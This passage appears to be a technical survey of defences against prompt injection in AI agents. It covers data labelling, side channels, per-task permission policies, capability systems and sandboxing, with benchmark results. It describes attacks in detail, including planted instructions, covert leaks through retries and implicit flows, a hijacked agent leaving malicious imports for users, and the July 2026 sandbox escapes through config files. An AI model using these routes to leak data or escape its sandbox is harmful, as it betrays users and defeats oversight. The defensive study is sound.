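At the start of each task, a model called the router reads the request and other trusted information, names the sources the user has pointed to, and changes any default that doesn't fit the task. While the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of everything it reads, using evidence such as an email's verified sender. Before each sensitive call, ordinary code also checks that every restricted value appears as a complete value in a source its rule allows, so an attacker's "evil.com" doesn't pass merely because a trusted text contains "notevil.com".

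In one test, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had linked to in an email and send her a summary. The router named Lily and the shared drive as sources, so the agent could use the link and Lily's email address. DRIFT refused the correct address because its checklist contained a guessed one.

Ma and colleagues prove that if a value appears only in text an attacker could write, it can't reach a parameter that has one of the first three rules in the table. The proof assumes that the platform's records of origin are accurate, that attackers can't write to the user's own records, and that the developer's list of sensitive parameters is complete. They also prove that rewording an injection never changes ROPE's decision about a given value. But ROPE checks only that a value appears in an accepted source, not how the agent chose it, so an attacker might still persuade the agent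 to pick the wrong one of two trusted addresses.

AgentDyn tests agents on tasks that often require them to change their plans. With GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of the tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded, and attackers who adapted to ROPE gained very little. The agent completed 18.3% of the tasks with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. CaMeL's result is consistent with its need to write a whole program in advance, though missing descriptions of tool formats could also have contributed.

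ROPE's usefulness depends heavily on the router. The router's input contains no injections, but the router can still make a poor choice. ROPE used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, and attack success rose to 5.8% with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Letting a router tighten the default rules but never loosen them brought attack success back to zero, but with that restriction the agent completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks when using the cheaper routers.

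Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 static attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. Another 21 put harmful content in a call with an acceptable destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

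The same problem can block legitimate tasks. One user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it by following the instructions on it. The supplier's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE refused the payment because it could not tell the real number from one an attacker had inserted.

### Leaks that the labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose it searches the public web for luxury cars only when the user's bank balance is high. Anyone who can see the search learns something about the balance, even though the search terms contain no figure from the account. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*. It is one kind of *side channel*, a route by which information escapes that a defence doesn't monitor.

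FIDES guarantees a property called *explicit secrecy*. If the agent performs the same actions on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results that an outsider can see must be identical. FIDES doesn't try to stop implicit flows, in which the outsider learns something from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that a stronger property, *noninterference*, would be impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. They note that web browsers and other systems have made the same compromise.

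CaMeL tracks some implicit flows. If a program sends an email only when a balance is high, CaMeL treats the decision to send it as secret and blocks the call. Garby and colleagues show that it can miss a less direct version. A program might set a public variable to "rich" and change it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable doesn't run. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when such a line runs, so the variable stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high.

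They also found a leak outside the tracked program. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. The loop can repeat this process until the whole secret has leaked. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators had already demonstrated two side channels, including one that uses error messages.

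For most agents, these side-channel leaks are a much smaller risk than the attacks that labels stop. Those attacks can forward a mailbox in one tool call, while a side channel usually reveals a little data at a time and needs a program with the right structure. The risk is greater for short secrets, such as passwords, and for agents that an attacker can trigger repeatedly.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes both of the leaks they describe. Their computer-checked proof shows that, in any program written in it, secrets can't affect the probabilities of public results, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

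### Who assigns the first label

Every guarantee in these systems depends on the labels data has when it enters. Narisetty and colleagues argue that real deployments will fail at this labeling step, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies it well enough. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system labels that text as trusted. They add that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

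A label can also be wrong because a trusted service passes on an outsider's words. In agentjacking, Sentry's server gave coding agents fake error reports that contained an attacker's command. A developer who labelled everything from Sentry as trusted would have labelled that command as trusted too, and every later check would have treated it as safe.

Labelling each field separately helps when a tool's output has a clear structure. An order history, for example, may contain the user's order numbers next to product descriptions that sellers wrote. ROPE trusts only the fields that the tool's documentation identifies as the user's data. If the documentation doesn't distinguish these fields from the others, ROPE trusts none of the output. Files and web pages don't have separate fields, so ROPE treats the whole text as untrusted unless it can verify who wrote it.

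Assigning confidentiality labels also involves guesswork. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, though someone may since have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. This would allow more tasks, but the guarantee would then depend on a classifier that an attacker can try to fool.

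Few organisations will label every tool before they start using an agent. *APPA* (2026) is designed to work with some labels missing. It records what is known about a piece of data, along with a list of sources that nobody has labelled yet. A call can pass only if it would still pass once those sources had labels. This avoids trusting a source because someone forgot to label it, but the agent may have to refuse many calls until someone adds the missing labels.

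### The work of writing policies

Someone also has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for 27 tools, partly because the policies for most of those tools didn't depend on the arguments passed to them. More precise rules take more work. To test CaMeL in three new environments, Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for the available actions and assigned trust labels to the fields of each tool's results. In those tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but completed only 13.3% of the ordinary tasks.

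ROPE reduces this work by offering a short list of rules. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table of sensitive parameters from the tools' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it. A mistake in the table is easier to find than one in a custom program, but any parameter missing from it is unprotected. The table also needs to be reviewed again whenever a developer adds a tool or changes what an existing one can do.

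## Limiting what each tool call may do

A developer can also restrict an agent without labelling any data, by checking each tool call against a list of what the task needs. An agent summarising a mailbox, for example, does not need to send money, so the check can refuse all payments during that task.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

This approach relies on two old ideas from computer security. *Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. A *reference monitor* is a component that enforces those permissions by checking each action against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to a 1972 report that J. P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, with three requirements:

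- The monitor is always invoked, so no action can go around it.
- It is tamperproof, so the programs it checks can't alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

These requirements help diagnose weaknesses in agent defences. A side channel violates the first requirement, because information gets out without passing the monitor. Narisetty and colleagues add that having a language model write the policy makes the third harder to meet. People can verify a short program that applies rules, but not the model that chose the rules.

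Many monitors for agents check the name of the tool and the values of its arguments, but not where those values came from. If a policy allows payments to either of two accounts, such a monitor can't detect whether the user or a stranger's email led the agent to pick one of them. FIDES and CaMeL can, because they label data. Checking values is much easier to add to an existing agent, since every call contains its arguments. Tracking origins from outside the agent may be impossible, because a monitor with access only to the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned a stranger's text into an argument.

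### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its privileges. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler could write to a billing file that ordinary users couldn't access. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and if a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

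*The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title, explains that before the write, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and the compiler could. The compiler had some permissions from the user and others from the company, and nothing in its request showed which it was using. Adding rules didn't solve the problem. The conditions for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen logical operators, and each change tended to open a security hole or break a legitimate program.

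An agent is in the compiler's position when it emails the user's files to an address it found in a stranger's message. It has the user's permission to send email, but the stranger chose the recipient.

Hardy's article presents *capabilities* as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. With capabilities, a Tymshare user would have given the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of a file name. Users would have had no token for the billing file, so they could not have passed one on.

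### How Progent checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies least privilege to tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions, such as a maximum amount or a fixed recipient. Ordinary code checks each call against the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can continue.

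Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so a model does most of this work:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so text in that result can't influence the decision.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
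4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

A policy update takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one blocked. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*. It guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow between approvals, but not that the remaining permissions are safe.

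Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead run it as a proxy between an existing agent and its model and tools, which requires no changes to the agent. But the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent, so for those tools it doesn't meet the requirement that a monitor always be invoked.

### A policy for one bank payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an $84 electricity bill to account 5512 and says that the bill is in a file called `march.txt`. A suitable policy would be:

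- Allow the agent to read `march.txt`.
- Allow a payment if the recipient is account 5512 and the amount is no more than $84.
- Block everything else.

An attacker has added a line to the file telling the agent to send $500 to account 9031. The model follows this instruction and requests both payments.

| Requested call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $84 to account 5512 | Allowed | The recipient and amount satisfy the payment rule |
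| Pay $500 to account 9031 | Refused | No rule allows a payment to this account |

The rules apply to each call separately, so a second payment of $84 to account 5512 would also pass unless the model had removed the permission after the first.

The policy is harder to write if the user says only "pay the bill in `march.txt`", because the account number isn't available to the model until the agent has read the file. If the first policy allows no payments, allowing this one is an expansion, and the approver has to judge whether the account on the bill is genuine. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, restricting them to the account on the bill is a narrowing, which Progent would apply automatically. It would do so even if an attacker had written the account number, because its solver compares what the two policies allow and doesn't track where the number came from. ROPE, which tracks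 origins, refused to pay a bill in this situation.

### Progent's results

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies.

Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion in these tests, to simulate a careless user. This made the tests more demanding but also removed Progent's main guarantee, since any expansion the model proposed took effect. The 1.0% therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies and was seldom fooled into loosening them. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer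 had few decisions to make. But that reviewer was unusually careful and would never have allowed payments without restricting the recipient.

Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped these attacks too. Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that change only the agent's reply or that work within the agent's permissions. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks of the second kind, which steer the agent towards a different hotel. In a small independent test, Narisetty and colleagues also found a large drop in successful attacks, but utility fell much more than in the researchers' own tests.

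### Who can write the right policy?

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly even when the policy is wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on these grounds, arguing that its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

Permissions are easier to set for a phone app than for an agent, because an app usually has a fixed purpose and its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no fixed purpose. The user gives it a task in a sentence, and that task may change as the agent works. According to the paper, reliably translating that sentence into a formal policy is an unsolved problem.

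If developers write one policy in advance, it will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. It may also permit a harmful action that looks harmless. For example, the Claude Code flaw that exposed developers' secrets arose because the agent could run `ping` without approval, and the address lookup that `ping` performs could carry the secrets out.

A model can write a policy for each task, but it may make mistakes. If it updates the policy after reading tool results, text planted in those results may also cause it to loosen the rules. Progent requires approval to loosen them, which protects the user only if the approver notices that something is wrong.

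*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the agent's security policy. That model receives the user's request and *trusted context*, which the developer selects. In the prototype, this context included the user's email addresses, the names of files and folders, and the date. For each tool, the model writes a condition and a reason in plain English that a person can check. The agent can still read everything, but ordinary code checks its actions against the fixed policy.

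Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, blocks all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security test of Conseca used one planted email, which contained instructions to forward messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The test shows that the right policy depends on the task, but it is too small to give an attack success rate.

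Like the planner in a fixed-plan design, Conseca's policy writer can't predict which tools an unread email will require. It can also write a bad rule for an ordinary task. For a user who wanted to answer urgent work emails, it required every reply to have "urgent" in the subject line, which would block a reply to an urgent message whose subject lacks that word. Developers can improve the policies by trusting more context, but an attacker may be able to write some of that context, such as an email address.

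Conseca also judges each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email may be harmless while flooding someone's inbox is not, and they leave rules about sequences of actions to future work.

### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

A good policy for a whole task can still give part of the system too much power. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) studies coding tasks that several agents share. An orchestrator assigns the work, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again. A shared policy has to allow edits because the patcher needs them. If an attacker plants a message in the test output telling the runner to replace a security key in the source code, the shared policy allows that edit too.

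Their system, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent opens the project's files, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need. It sees only the user's request and the names of the files and folders.
2. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants only those that fall within the ceiling.
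4. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

Each CapScope permission combines a type of action (read, write or run) with a scope, such as one folder or one command. CapScope stores the permissions outside the models' context, so nothing an agent reads can forge or widen one. Bouras and colleagues call it a reference monitor rather than a true capability system, because the model refers to files by name and the monitor checks whether the model may use them.

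They tested four setups on five small Python bugs. In each run, they planted an instruction in one of five places, including the project's README, a comment in the code and the test output. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, all on the small model qwen3.5-flash.

| Setup | Attacks carried out | Bugs fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
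| One fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked well-known dangers, such as deleting files or opening password files, but it was almost useless here because the planted instructions asked for ordinary actions, such as running one of the project's own utilities. CapScope did little to stop agents from requesting the planted action, which they still did in 34 of its 75 runs, but it blocked the request in nearly all of those 34.

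All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent receives broader permissions than its job needs, or if planted text influences what the orchestrator delegates. The patcher could also still follow a planted instruction to write bad code in a file it is allowed to edit.

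CapScope more than doubled the average running time, partly because agents kept retrying calls it had refused. The median was lower, at 208 seconds. Only two of its seven failed repairs happened because the ceiling left out a necessary permission. But predicting the right files is fairly easy for a small bug, and Bouras and colleagues expect more omissions in large changes to a codebase.

### Deciding who may fill in each field

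An agent with narrow permissions can still be a confused deputy if an attacker supplies the details of a tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results as an issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one of the PDFs tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead. A policy that allows the agent to create issues on GitHub won't stop this, because the attacker's repository is also on GitHub.

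The same mistake can happen without an attacker. If the extraction tool returns all the text as one block, the agent might misread a table heading as the name of the repository.

Their system, IntentCap, divides a permission into fields and assigns each field to one source:

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, chosen files, destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure |
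| Tool definitions | The available functions and the access they use |
| Results from tools and files | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

In IntentCap, a model proposes a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one operation. In the example, the lease allows one new issue and expires after use. The repository's name must be copied from specific words in the user's request, while the body of the issue may draw on the PDFs. Ordinary code checks these conditions before the call runs. If the model proposes the attacker's repository, the code refuses because the model can't point to matching words in the request. This makes IntentCap closer to ROPE and the systems that label data than to Progent.

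Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. To test whether separating the four sources mattered, they merged them into a single trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). In a separate test of legitimate actions, it passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks.

These results are good evidence for separating the sources, but weak evidence that IntentCap would protect a working agent. Replaying recorded events doesn't show whether an attacker could get text into the wrong category, or how often a live agent would fail to produce an acceptable lease. Zheng and colleagues have yet to measure attack success in complete tasks, test adaptive attacks or report how much the checks slow an agent down.

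### Permissions that a compiler can check

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capabilities in the original sense. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of making ordinary tool calls. A capability is a value in the program, such as an object that gives access to one folder. The compiler checks how the program uses these values and prevents the program from running if it breaks the rules.

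The check works because Scala can record in each value's type which capabilities that value could use. A function that writes to a file has a different type from one that only does a calculation. If TACIT gives a program access to a folder for a few lines of code, the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access for later. TACIT also bans language features that would let the agent disguise a value's type, so the agent can't forge a capability.

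TACIT uses the same method to protect secrets. It puts a confidential document in a wrapper and lets the agent apply only *pure* functions, which have no capabilities, to the contents. A pure function can count the words in a contract but can't print, save or send them. Its result stays in a wrapper too. A separate, trusted model can summarise the document for the user, while the agent's own model sees only a placeholder for the summary. This protects the document even if an attacker controls the agent's model.

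Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and type of trial | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions | 100% | 100% |
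| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The planted instructions rarely worked even without the wrapper, so most of the measured benefit came from defending against malicious users. The stronger argument for TACIT is that the compiler's decision doesn't depend on how persuasive an instruction is.

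The researchers also tested TACIT on AgentDojo with two models. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, and in that case the agent had merely quoted a hotel review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the workspace tasks and 48% of the Slack tasks, while CaMeL's creators had reported 81% and 69%, so the researchers' description of the two systems' utility as comparable is generous for that model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems were much closer except on travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64% and CaMeL 1%.

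The agents seemed able to write Scala without much trouble. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a coding benchmark, MiniMax M2.5's score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%. The agents had to correct and resubmit at most 8% of their customer-service programs.

Someone still has to decide which capabilities an agent receives and which files are confidential. Developers have to describe their tools in Scala, which took a few hundred lines for each set of customer-service tools, and trust the library that connects those tools to the outside world. A program could also reveal one bit of a secret through a side channel, by taking longer to run when the secret has a certain value.

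TACIT's protection also ends when the agent starts another program, such as a build tool, because the compiler hasn't checked that program's code. TACIT can limit which commands the agent may run, but not what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox.

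## Isolating the code an agent runs

TACIT can check a program that the agent writes, but not a build tool that the program starts. Coding agents constantly start such tools to install packages, run tests and execute scripts that strangers wrote, usually through a shell. A *sandbox* is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. It applies the same limits to all of this code, whoever wrote it and whatever led the agent to run it.

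### Why a list of approved commands says little

A shell command can do almost anything the user's account can do, whereas an email tool does one thing, and its arguments show who will receive the message. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool was a shell. The agents used it to read files, edit code, install packages and contact servers, so a rule that allowed the shell would have allowed all of these actions.

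Approving commands by name is only a little better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that `find`, a command for searching files, can also run code on the files it finds. They suggest giving the agent a simpler search tool that can't run code. A test runner is harder to replace, because its purpose is to run the project's code. If an attacker has changed one of the tests, the approved command runs the attacker's code.

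In 0DIN's demonstration, the text of the agent's command did not show what the setup script would fetch once it was running. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks a command against permission rules before it starts, mostly by its text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

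### Three designs for a coding agent

In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare three designs for a coding assistant that reads online documentation, installs packages and commits code. Hostile documentation or third-party code could make the assistant write insecure code, import a malicious package, or leak data through a commit or a web request.

In the simplest design, the user approves sensitive actions, such as installing a package. This gives up much of the agent's automation, and a hijacked agent can avoid the approval step by leaving the harmful action for someone else. Instead of installing a malicious package, it can add a line of code that imports one. The code then fails to compile, and the user may install the missing package to fix it. The agent can also write code that leaks data through a web request when somebody runs the program.

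A somewhat safer design lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this makes the agent much less useful. This is plausible because programmers often depend on libraries and web pages that nobody in their organisation has checked. The protection also depends on which sources are trusted, as agentjacking showed.

In the safest of the three designs, a quarantined model reads the untrusted material and converts it into a strictly formatted list of a library's functions. The coding agent gets none of the explanations or examples. Willison's doubt about short function names applies here, but an attacker would have very little room to write an instruction. The design has a larger gap because the format restricts only what the agent reads. If the agent then installs the library, the library's code runs with whatever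 access the agent's environment gives it.

### Limits on files, network and processes

For example, Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands enforces its limits with the operating system's isolation features, using Seatbelt on a Mac and the bubblewrap tool on Linux.

*File limits* control which folders a command can read or change. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. It can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks them.

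*Network limits* control which servers a command can contact. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested address against a list of approved domains. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain.

*Process limits* stop a command from escaping the sandbox through another program. Any program the command starts has the same restrictions. The sandbox also has to restrict requests to programs already running outside it. On a Mac, for example, it blocks the messages that applications use to control each other, because a command could otherwise use them to make the system launch an unrestricted program.

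A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, because an attacker can get around either limit alone. Suppose an attacker has put hostile code in a test script. If the sandbox only stops the script from changing files outside the project, the script can still read the developer's access keys and send them to the attacker. Limiting only network access keeps the script from sending the keys out, but the script can still change a file that the developer's shell loads at startup. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox and can use the network freely.

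Relaxing one limit can also weaken the other. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, because anyone can have an account there. By default, the proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the domain name the command supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

These limits would have helped against several of the attacks on coding agents. Without network access, 0DIN's setup script could not have fetched its command. But users who ask an agent to set up a project usually want it to download packages, so somebody has to decide which servers the agent may contact.

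### Containers, virtual machines and separate credentials

A sandbox around each shell command leaves out the rest of the agent. Claude Code's own file tools run outside it and follow permission rules instead. MCP servers, which may come from strangers and need checks of their own, run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares this sandbox with boundaries that enclose more:

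| Boundary | What it encloses |
|---|---|
| Sandbox for each command | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Sandbox around the agent | The whole agent, including its file tools and local MCP servers |
| Container | The agent and its development environment |
| Virtual machine | The agent and a complete operating system |

A container normally shares the host computer's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates code more strongly but takes more work to set up. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes gVisor, an option in between that intercepts a container's requests to the host kernel and handles them in a separate, restricted kernel.

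Even a virtual machine can't protect what its owner puts inside it from an agent running there. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, and that one with write access to a project can damage it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or jobs that must not share data.

Keeping credentials outside the environment limits the damage further. The companies do this in different ways:

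- OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work.
- Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine. The proxy gives the agent a credential with narrower permissions.
- On a user's own machine, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The network proxy substitutes the real value in requests to servers the user has chosen.

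A stolen placeholder is useless because it works only through that proxy. However, a hijacked agent can still misuse its access during the session. If the agent can push code to a repository, it can push malicious code there without learning the password.

### Default isolation in coding agents

Among the main products, Codex turns on its local sandbox by default, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) require the user to enable theirs.

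| Product | On by default? | File limits | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's machine | Yes | Writes only to the workspace and temporary folders | No access |
| Codex, in the cloud | Yes | Separate container | No access after setup |
| Claude Code, on the user's machine | No | When on, writes only to the project and temporary folders | When on, approved domains only |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | Yes | Separate virtual machine | Default list of approved domains |
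| Gemini CLI, on a Mac | No | When on, writes only inside the project | Few restrictions in the default profile |

The Codex defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of mid-2026. By default, Codex also answers web searches from a stored index instead of live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant fresh text. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it contact expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A newer feature, labeled beta in OpenAI's *Permissions*, lets users save named sets of limits. One set might let commands edit a project but not read the files in it that contain passwords.

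OpenAI and Anthropic both say a sandbox lets an agent work with fewer approval requests. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex can work on its own within the sandbox's limits and asks only when it needs to go beyond them. When its sandbox is off, Claude Code depends on permission rules and the user's answers to its approval prompts.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't guarantee that every command runs inside it. If the computer doesn't support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves this second attempt, so the user may see no prompt. A repository's settings files can also loosen some of the limits unless stricter settings lock them, and in many attacks the repository is what the user should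 not trust. Anthropic says the per-command sandbox is not enough for an agent that works fully unattended, and recommends enclosing the whole agent.

Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* gives less detail about what the defaults prevent. It explains that users turn the sandbox on with a command-line option or a setting, and that the default Mac profile then restricts writes outside the project but allows most other operations. This is little more than a limit on file writes, so hostile code could probably still read a secret key and send it to an attacker.

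### The July 2026 sandbox escapes

In July 2026, Pillar Security described seven ways for an agent to get past its restrictions in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) traces most of them to the mistaken assumption that an agent that can write only inside a project can't affect anything outside it.

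Besides source code, project folders contain configuration files that control how other software builds, tests and checks the project, and code editors often act on these files automatically. In four of the seven findings, the agent wrote or changed a file, as its sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then used the file and ran the attacker's code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had described a hijacked agent that leaves harmful code for a person to run. Here the editor could run it, perhaps almost immediately, without anyone making a further mistake.

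The remaining findings had other causes:

- Antigravity's Mac sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete.
- Codex treated a command as safe because of its name, although some arguments made it do more than read files.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact a privileged background service on the same computer, which could do things that the agent could not.

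The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* therefore slightly overstates the point, since the Antigravity finding was a gap in the sandbox itself. But no agent had to exploit a flaw in the operating system's isolation features. The makers erred in what they chose to allow and what they left outside the sandbox.

Cohen and colleagues list all five findings outside Antigravity as fixed. Cursor's fixes came with security advisories, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the Codex command flaw, which it rated high severity. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, because an attack would require social engineering or a user who trusts a malicious repository. That reason is not very reassuring for a coding tool, because developers often open unfamiliar repositories. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch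 either flaw.

The researchers recommend that sandboxes forbid everything by default and allow only what the agent needs. They say products should treat configuration files that can start programs as sensitive, and ask before an agent changes one. They also recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and judging a command by its arguments and effects. Pillar sells software that monitors what happens to files an agent has written, so it benefits if the problem seems large, but the vendors' fixes are good independent evidence that the flaws were real.

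Protecting particular files is the easiest of these measures to add. Claude Code, which was not among the four products, blocks sandboxed commands from changing editor settings, shell startup files and several other files inside the project. Codex makes its own configuration and the folder that holds a project's version history read-only. But a new editor extension may act on a file that nobody thought to list, which is the same weakness that Antigravity's list of dangers has.

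Users can also weaken the isolation by exempting tools that don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic warns that if an exempted tool acts on a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then run the tool outside the sandbox.

Running the editor and its helper programs in the same virtual machine as the agent would reduce the dependence on a complete list. A helper that ran the attacker's code would then have little more access than the agent already had. This protection ends when someone runs the project outside that machine, so the code still needs review.

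### Testing tool-call controls on a shell agent

A sandbox limits what code can reach, but it can't check whether the user wanted an action within those limits. CaMeL and Progent address this problem for agents with structured tool calls. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested whether similar controls would protect an agent that works through a shell.

The INFUSE benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 planted attacks. The attacks try to steal data, damage files, gain privileges, disable safeguards or bring in malicious software. Across 19 models with no added defence, a model acting as judge found that 19.6% of attacks had compromised the agent. Every run took place in a container with restricted network access. The container protected the researchers' computers, but it could not stop an agent from damaging the project inside.

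Progent takes a tool's name and arguments as input, which a shell command doesn't provide. The researchers therefore split each command into the programs it starts and the places it can send or write data. Ordinary code checked these against a list derived from the user's task and blocked anything not on it. For CaMeL, they kept the principle that only the user's request may determine where data can go and enforced it with a fixed check on commands, without reproducing CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model.

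The researchers tested five models on 200 combinations of task and attack for each setup. The table gives percentages. They did not record task completion for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

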